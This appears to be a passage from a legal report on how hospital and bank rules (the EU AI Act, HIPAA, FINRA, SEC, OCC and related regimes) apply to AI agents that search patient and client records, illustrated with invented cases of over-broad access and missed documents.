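The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed rules for high-risk systems, and imposes transparency duties on some others. It has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models. The high-risk rules matter most to hospitals, but they don't apply yet. The European Parliament's guide *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the dates as amended this year by the Digital Omnibus. Rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028.

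A record-searching agent can be high-risk in two ways. The first is if it is used for a purpose listed in Annex III, which includes emergency triage and decisions by public authorities about who is eligible for healthcare services. The second is if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and product law requires an outside body to assess it.

| What the agent does | High-risk under the AI Act? |
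|---|---|
| Finds appointment or billing records for a clerk | No |
| Finds a documented drug reaction for a doctor | Depends on whether it is a medical device |
| Recommends an antibiotic for a particular patient | Probably, as a medical device |
| Ranks emergency patients by urgency | Yes, under Annex III |

The second row is the difficult one. EU guidance on medical software excludes "simple search", such as finding documents by date or title, but not searches that interpret records to identify medical findings. An agent that reads free text to find a possible penicillin reaction looks more like an interpretive search. If its maker intends doctors to use the answers for treatment, the agent could well count as a medical device, and most software that informs treatment decisions needs an outside assessment. The same agent might therefore fall outside FDA regulation and still be high-risk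 in Europe.

The EU AI Act exempts some Annex III systems from the high-risk category if they only do narrow or preparatory work. Many triage agents won't qualify, because the exemption excludes systems that profile people, and automatically evaluating a person's health counts as profiling.

High-risk systems must log events automatically, and hospitals must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months is short for medical care, since a patient may not sue until years later. The system's design must also let the person overseeing it understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to trust a system's output too much), reject its output and stop it. The hospital must assign this oversight to someone with the training and authority to do it. Assigning a doctor who has only 30 seconds to check each answer would be a weak way to meet this requirement.

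In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the amendment mostly delayed the rules and made cosmetic changes. But some delay was reasonable, because the technical standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by October 2026. Hospitals should still ask vendors about logging and oversight now, because some of today's agents will probably be in use when the rules start to apply.

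### One question, 40 charts

Suppose Dr Ortiz asks an agent whether her patient Maria Garcia has ever reacted to penicillin. The agent searches by name instead of patient number and reads 40 charts, 39 of which belong to other people. Its answer mentions only Dr Ortiz's patient.

Under HIPAA, this counts as a use even if no person saw the other charts, because the definition of "use" includes examining and analysing data. Dr Ortiz had a proper purpose, but the 39 charts weren't necessary for it. Whether the hospital broke the law depends mainly on whether it had made reasonable efforts to prevent this. Giving the agent access to every chart, with no limit tied to the open patient, would be strong evidence that it hadn't. If the hospital had set and tested such a limit, and it failed once because of an unusual bug, the hospital has a good defence.

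Even if there was a violation, it probably wasn't a reportable breach. One exception covers unintentional, good-faith access by staff or another person acting under the hospital's authority, if nobody then misuses the data. Software isn't a person, so it is unclear whether the exception covers the agent's reading or only Dr Ortiz's request. The hospital can avoid this question by applying the four factors. The charts were sensitive, but the data stayed within systems the hospital controlled and nobody viewed it, so the probability of compromise is low.

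Small changes to the facts lead to different results:

| What happened | Violation of HIPAA? | Notice to patients? |
|---|---|---|
| A tested one-chart limit failed, and nothing from the other charts reached anyone | Probably not | Probably not |
| The hospital had set no limit, and nothing from the other charts reached anyone | Probably | Probably not |
| The question was who might have infected Garcia, and the other 39 patients shared her ward | No, if the agent read only what it needed | No |
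| The answer included another patient's diagnosis, and Dr Ortiz copied it into a letter to Garcia | Yes | Probably, to that patient |
| A nurse used the agent to look up 39 neighbours | Yes | Probably, to all 39 |
| The agent sent the charts to a model company with no contract | Yes | Probably, to all 40, including Garcia |

In the first two cases, the hospital's evidence is the agent's credential and settings that day, its searches, the list of charts, the text sent to the model, and the answer. The hospital also needs the vendor's contract and records of what the vendor kept. The hospital's access policy and test results help show whether its efforts were reasonable. The hospital bears the burden of proof, so if the log shows only "40 charts viewed" under Dr Ortiz's name, it will struggle to show that nobody read them.

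If the hospital discovers a reportable breach on 3 November 2026, it must notify the patients by 2 January 2027 at the latest. Because only 39 or 40 people are affected, it has until 1 March 2027 to notify HHS. In the EU, it would normally have until 6 November to notify the regulator. An EU hospital that decides the risk is too low to report must still document the incident.

In *I v. Finland* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Finland had violated a nurse's right to privacy because the hospital where she worked hadn't adequately protected her patient record. The nurse, who had HIV, suspected that colleagues had read her chart. She couldn't prove it because the hospital's log kept only the five most recent consultations and didn't name the people who had viewed the record.

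### Liability for a missed fact

If the agent misses a penicillin reaction and the patient is harmed, a US patient can't sue under HIPAA and would normally bring a malpractice claim under state law instead. The patient would have to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. There seems to be no settled case law on record-searching agents, so what follows applies ordinary legal principles.

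The doctor is the most obvious defendant. A court would ask whether the doctor did what a careful doctor would have done, such as asking the patient about allergies or checking the allergy field. Relying on the agent to find a 2011 note in a chart of 400 might be reasonable, but less so if its answer included a warning that the search covered only two years.

The hospital may be liable for its employee's mistake and also for its own. A patient could argue that the hospital never tested the agent, ignored reports of missed notes, or gave the agent too little access to find the reaction. An instruction to "verify all answers" may be a weak defence if the hospital knew staff had no time to do so.

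Careful testing can also create evidence against a hospital. If its own test found that the agent missed 10% of serious reactions, an injured patient's lawyer may ask why doctors were using it. But a hospital that didn't test would have to explain why not, and it would know less about how to prevent the injury. How the agent compares with ordinary care matters too, because a doctor who skims 400 notes by hand will also miss some reactions.

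The vendor is harder to hold liable in the US, where courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, and contracts often shift the risk to the hospital. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes claims against vendors easier. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly includes software, and lets an injured person claim for a defect without proving that the maker was careless. A court can presume a defect if the maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence. One missed note wouldn't by itself prove that the agent was defective.

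### Enforcement so far

Regulators don't appear to have announced any HIPAA penalty over a record-searching agent, but older cases show how they treat the same weaknesses when people exploit them. In 2017, Memorial Healthcare System in Florida paid $5.5 million after someone used the login of an affiliated practice's former employee to open records for a year. The hospital system hadn't reviewed its access logs properly, although it had identified the risk several times. In 2023, Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington state paid $240,000 after 23 security guards allegedly used their logins to look at records without a job-related reason.

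European regulators have also penalised excessive access. Portugal's regulator fined a hospital in Barreiro €400,000 in 2018, partly because its system had 985 active doctor accounts for only 296 doctors. An agent that can open every chart raises a similar concern.

The closest case to one about a record-searching agent involved accuracy claims by a vendor, Pieces Technologies. The company sold at least four Texas hospitals software that summarised patients' charts, and advertised a severe hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong. In a September 2024 settlement, Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to explain its accuracy measures and disclose known risks. Under the statistical "rule of three", a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to support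 such a rate with 95% confidence.

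## What does the law require of banks?

A US bank's duties depend on which of its businesses uses the agent. Its securities firm, which trades for clients and recommends investments, is regulated by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and FINRA, and must apply existing rules on supervision and record-keeping to AI agents. Its deposit-taking bank is regulated by banking regulators, whose main guidance on checking models has excluded agents since April 2026. Neither set of rules sets a minimum accuracy for an agent that reads client files.

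### Supervision at securities firms

FINRA Rule 3110 requires a firm to have a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to make its staff comply with securities law and FINRA's own rules. The firm must have written procedures and name qualified supervisors. In June 2024, FINRA reminded firms in Notice 24-09 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool, whether the firm builds it or buys it.

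Under this standard, one wrong answer doesn't prove a violation. A firm that tested its agent on real client files, told advisers what it tends to miss and checked a sample of its answers has a reasonable defence when the agent misses something. Without any of these steps, the firm would struggle to argue that its system was reasonably designed.

FINRA's 2026 oversight report came out in December 2025 and was the first to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The examples in this table are invented.

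| Risk in FINRA's report | Example with client files |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | The agent saves a summary to the client's file before anyone has checked it |
| Scope and authority | An adviser asks about one client, and the agent also opens the files of the client's relatives |
| Auditability | After a dozen searches, nobody can tell why the agent left out a letter |
| Data sensitivity | The agent copies tax details into a summary that other teams can read |
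| Domain knowledge | The agent doesn't realise that "discretion withdrawn" means the adviser must ask before each trade |

FINRA suggests that firms store logs of prompts and outputs, track which model version they used and when, and have people review outputs for errors. It describes these as steps firms "may want to consider", and its report creates no new duties.

Law firms often make FINRA's suggestions sound firmer than they are. Shumaker's *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services* describes FINRA's report as recommending explicit human checkpoints before an agent acts, but FINRA only lists where to put human oversight as one thing firms might consider. DLA Piper (2025) takes the report to mean that FINRA expects at least some human oversight or adjusted quality-control testing. Examiners will probably look for this, since they have to judge whether a firm's system is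 reasonable and FINRA's suggestions are an obvious comparison. A firm can still choose other controls if it can explain why they work.

FINRA's 2027 report, published on 7 December 2026, is more specific about agents. Almazora reports that it suggests firms give agents narrow access to systems, block them from trading, making payments or changing accounts, keep detailed logs of their activity, and establish clear authority to shut them down. A quarter of member firms have told FINRA that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

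### Are prompts and answers records?

SEC Rule 17a-4 requires a securities firm to keep "originals of all communications received and copies of all communications sent" that relate to its business, including internal memos. The firm must keep most of them for at least three years. FINRA Rule 4511 requires members to keep the records that SEC and FINRA rules call for, and sets a six-year period when no other rule specifies one. Electronic storage must either prevent changes or keep an audit trail that lets the firm recreate the original.

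Neither regulator has decided whether a prompt to an AI tool, or the tool's answer, is a communication. Diamond and Sheridan set out the arguments on both sides in *AI Prompts and Responses*.

The main argument against keeping prompts is that communication takes place between people, and that a prompt is more like a database search or a spreadsheet formula, which firms don't generally have to keep. The rule also covers only communications about a firm's "business as such", which might exclude a prompt about drafting a compliance policy. This second argument looks weak. Arete Wealth Management argued in a federal case that it didn't have to keep certain text messages, including some about compliance, partly because the phrase was too vague. It lost that argument in February 2026.

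The opposing argument is that a prompt is a communication because it often goes to an outside company whose staff may review it. But by that reasoning, a firm that ran the same model on its own servers might not have to keep anything, which would be odd. FINRA also holds firms responsible for what their chatbots tell customers, but that doesn't settle how the rules treat a summary that only an adviser reads.

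The best argument for keeping prompts and answers is the purpose of the rule. If a junior employee summarised a client's file in a memo to an adviser, the firm would have to keep the memo. It makes little sense to let the firm delete the same summary because software wrote it. The US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* takes a similar approach for federal agencies. Whether AI material is a record depends on its use, such as whether the agency relied on it for a decision. The guidance doesn't apply to securities firms, but a summary that an adviser relied on for an investment recommendation would probably pass the same test.

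The dispute matters most when the adviser only reads the answer, because the firm already has to keep any email the adviser pastes it into.

The question was still open in September, when *AI compliance* (Diana, Craparo and colleagues, 2026) discussed it. Firms have to choose a policy in the meantime. Saurack advises them to treat AI interactions tied to customer information as records by default. Shumaker's advice is narrower and covers logs from supervision, recommendations and customer interactions.

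Diamond and Sheridan think the SEC is unlikely to seek large fines over missing prompts under the current administration. But a firm that must keep a summary from December 2026 for three years would have to be able to produce it until December 2029, almost a year into the next presidential term.

### Model risk management at banks

Model risk management is a bank's process for approving, validating and monitoring the models it relies on. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on this process, usually known by the Fed's label, SR 11-7. The agencies told banks to keep an inventory of their models and have people independent of the developers challenge those models. Validators were to check whether a model's method made sense, whether the model kept working, and whether its estimates matched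 what later happened.

SR 11-7 defined a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates. Software that estimates a borrower's chance of default at 4% clearly fits that definition, but it's less obvious that an agent that writes a paragraph about the borrower's file does. A cautious bank might have validated the agent anyway.

On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Fed and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7, the guidance on model risk management. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) explains that they also withdrew related documents, including 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. The new guidance still covers model development, validation, monitoring and governance, but the regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Examiners won't criticise a bank just for not following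 it.

The new guidance also leaves out generative and agentic AI, which the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes as "novel and rapidly evolving". If a large bank uses a statistical model to score a loan application and an agent to summarise the documents behind it, the guidance covers the score but not the summary, even though a missed document could change the decision just as much.

In October 2025, however, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) had asked regulators to clarify how the existing guidance applied to AI, and argued that its principles should apply. An opinion article in American Banker criticizes the new version for leaving bankers to sort out the problems of agentic AI themselves.

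Banks still have general duties to manage risk, and Sullivan & Cromwell point out that these duties cover generative and agentic AI. According to KPMG (2026), examiners can also criticise poor risk management when it leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. A bank whose agent repeatedly missed loans above the policy limit couldn't defend itself by saying that the guidance excludes agents.

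### The OCC's framework for examiners

In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of generative and agentic AI. The framework sets no enforceable standards, and banks don't have to assess themselves against it, but it is the best public guide to what an OCC examiner may ask.

The framework suggests classifying a system by the consequences of a failure, how much authority the bank has given it, and how closely people oversee it. A simple program that can start payments may therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. An agent that reads client files is harder to classify because it can't move money itself, but a loan officer might do so after relying on its summary.

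According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), before a bank introduces an agent, it may want to document the agent's purpose, who can use it, which data it can reach, and when a person must review its work or suspend it. Under the framework, the bank also has to manage prompts, outputs and logs as new data. Another sensible suggestion is to monitor rare but harmful errors as well as average performance.

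The framework applies only to banks that the OCC supervises. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for its own examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). To prepare, banks can also use the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which came from a partnership with the US Treasury (Taft, *AI in the Crosshairs*).

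Examiners are asking more about AI while their power to criticise banks is shrinking. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cites a June Reuters report that regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations. In August, the OCC and FDIC told examiners to focus on material financial risks and limited how far back they can look (Sanneh, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*, 2026). The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, citing risks from AI, has asked regulators to scrap policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

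### Customer data and vendors

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 is the main US law on financial customers' privacy. Under it, banking regulators require each bank to have a written security programme, restrict access to authorised people and oversee vendors that handle customer data. The law mostly limits what a bank shares with outsiders. It has no close equivalent of HIPAA's minimum-necessary rule for internal use, so a bank that lets an agent search every client file may be taking a security risk without clearly breaking a privacy rule.

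Securities firms follow the SEC's version, Regulation S-P. Most had to comply with stricter amendments by December 2025, and smaller firms by June 2026. A firm must notify customers within 30 days of learning that someone probably accessed their sensitive information without authorisation, half the time HIPAA allows. It doesn't have to if it investigates and finds that substantial harm or inconvenience is unlikely.

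The firm must also make sure that vendors report breaches of their systems within 72 hours. If a vendor that hosts an agent discovers a breach on 3 November and tells the firm on 6 November, the firm has until 6 December to notify customers.

Saurack suggests that an AI vendor may count as a service provider under the amended rule if its tool draws on client data. The firm's contract with the vendor would then need much the same protections as a hospital's contract with its vendor. Goodwin (2026) reports that FINRA suggests firms ask how their existing vendors use generative AI and ban them from putting sensitive data into "open-source" tools. Public chatbots that keep what users type are presumably the greater danger, since an open-source model on a firm's own servers needn't send data anywhere.

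Joint guidance from 2023 on third-party relationships covers how deposit-taking banks choose a vendor, negotiate the contract, monitor the service and end it. A bank remains responsible for any activity it outsources.

### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is stricter about explanations than any of the guidance on AI. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender normally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell a consumer its decision. If it refuses credit, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. "You did not meet our internal standards" isn't specific enough, and the reasons must describe what the lender actually considered. Lenders must meet these requirements even if their software is complicated.

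The duty can also expose a missed document. Suppose an applicant earns $48,000 from one job and $20,000 from another, and the agent misses the payslips from the second. The loan officer refuses the loan and writes in the letter that the reason is "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". That is the officer's real reason, but it is based on the wrong income. The applicant knows about both jobs and has a good chance of noticing the mistake, especially if the letter includes the income figure.

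This doesn't work for mistakes in the applicant's favour. If the agent misses a debt and the bank approves the loan, nobody gets a letter explaining why. The bank needs its own checks to find those mistakes.

### The EU, the UK and Singapore

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and investment firms since January 2025. It requires them to manage technology risks, test their systems, report major incidents and keep a register of technology suppliers. Contracts with suppliers must cover matters such as data protection, service levels and termination. Contracts for critical or important functions must also include inspection rights for the bank and an exit plan. A company that hosts an agent's model would normally count as a supplier. DORA is mainly about keeping systems secure and available, so an agent that misses a document while running normally probably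 wouldn't cause a reportable incident.

The AI Act treats systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Its rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027. An agent that assesses whether an applicant can repay a loan is probably high-risk, but one that only fetches payslips for a loan officer probably isn't. Lenders that use high-risk systems will have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights, and applicants will be able to ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision.

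Borrowers will get some of these rights before 2027, because the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive applies from 20 November 2026. If a lender uses automated processing to assess a consumer, the consumer can ask for an explanation, give their own view and have a person review the decision.

The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's model-risk principles, in force since May 2024, define models more broadly than the new US guidance does. They include methods with qualitative outputs, which could cover a written summary of a client file. The principles apply to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. UK regulators can also hold a named senior manager personally responsible for failures in their area.

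Singapore relies more on guidance for AI itself. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published voluntary principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in 2018, and in November 2025 it proposed broader guidelines on AI risk that cover generative AI and agents. Its binding technology rules require banks to notify MAS within an hour of discovering a serious system failure or security incident. Like DORA's reporting duty, this requirement is poorly suited to cases where an agent's only failure is an incomplete answer.

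### A restriction the agent missed

Ruth Keller, an invented client of a US securities firm, is 71. In March 2024, she wrote to the firm asking it to keep her savings in investments she could sell within a month, because she might need to pay for a care home. The firm scanned the letter into her file. In December 2026, her adviser asks an agent to summarise the file before a meeting. The summary mentions her age, her moderate tolerance for risk and her wish for more income, but not the letter. The adviser recommends a fund that makes private loans and isn't traded on an exchange, and Keller invests $200,000.

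Funds like this typically let investors cash out only about 5% of all shares each quarter. At the Blackstone Private Credit Fund, investors asked to cash out roughly 10% of shares in the quarter to June 2026, according to Almazora. If Keller's fund were in the same position and shared the available cash in proportion to requests, she could ask for all $200,000 and get about $100,000 that quarter.

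The SEC's Regulation Best Interest applies to recommendations to ordinary customers like Keller. The adviser and the firm must use reasonable diligence, care and skill, and must have a reasonable basis for believing that the recommendation is in her best interest. Among other things, they must consider her need to get at her money. They would struggle to argue that they couldn't have known about this need, because the letter was in the firm's file.

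The adviser is responsible for relying on the summary without checking the file or asking Keller when she might need the money. Asking her would probably have caught the mistake, whatever the agent had missed. The firm is responsible for the recommendation and, separately, for supervising reasonably. Baker Donelson wrote that "The AI did it" will not be a defence.

A supervisor who approved the sale could also be at fault. According to Almazora, FINRA's 2027 report highlights the practice of having a supervisor approve every customer purchase of private credit in advance. That approval would protect Keller only if the supervisor looked beyond the agent's summary.

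FINRA can't discipline the agent's vendor unless the vendor is also a member, though the firm may have a claim against the vendor under their contract. Keller would normally bring her own claim against the firm in arbitration. Regulation Best Interest doesn't give customers a new right to sue, so she would rely on other grounds, such as negligence.

An examiner may well look at a case like this, because the SEC plans new reviews of compliance with Regulation Best Interest in 2027 (Almazora, 2026, *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*). The examiner would probably ask for the following evidence.

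| Evidence | What it could show | Must the firm keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keller's letter and account record | What the firm knew about her needs | Yes |
| Messages between Keller and the adviser | What the adviser asked and recommended | Yes |
| The prompt and the summary | Whether the agent omitted the letter or the adviser overlooked it | Disputed |
| The agent's searches, results and model version | Whether the agent failed to find the letter or found it and left it out | No specific rule |
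| Written procedures for using the agent | Whether advisers had to check the file themselves | Yes, if they are part of its supervisory procedures |
| Test results on scanned letters | Whether the firm knew about the weakness | No specific rule |
| The vendor contract | Whether the vendor had to report model changes | Yes |

The law is least clear about the summary, which would best explain the mistake. If the firm hasn't kept it, the examiner will see only that an adviser recommended an unsuitable fund despite a letter in the file.

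The logs can also help the firm find other clients affected by the same error. Suppose the agent has summarised 3,000 files and missed Keller's letter because the firm never made its scanned letters searchable. If the logs show which documents each search returned, the firm can compare them with its list of scanned letters and might find 60 clients whose letters the agent never saw. Without the logs, it may have to review all 3,000 files.

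At a deposit-taking bank, the same kind of omission might hide a limit on how much a borrower can owe. The bank would bear any loss on the loan, and an OCC examiner could ask who was responsible for the agent, what the bank had approved it to do and how the bank monitored it. Under the August standards, one missed limit on a small loan probably wouldn't lead to formal criticism, but the same mistake across a large loan portfolio could.
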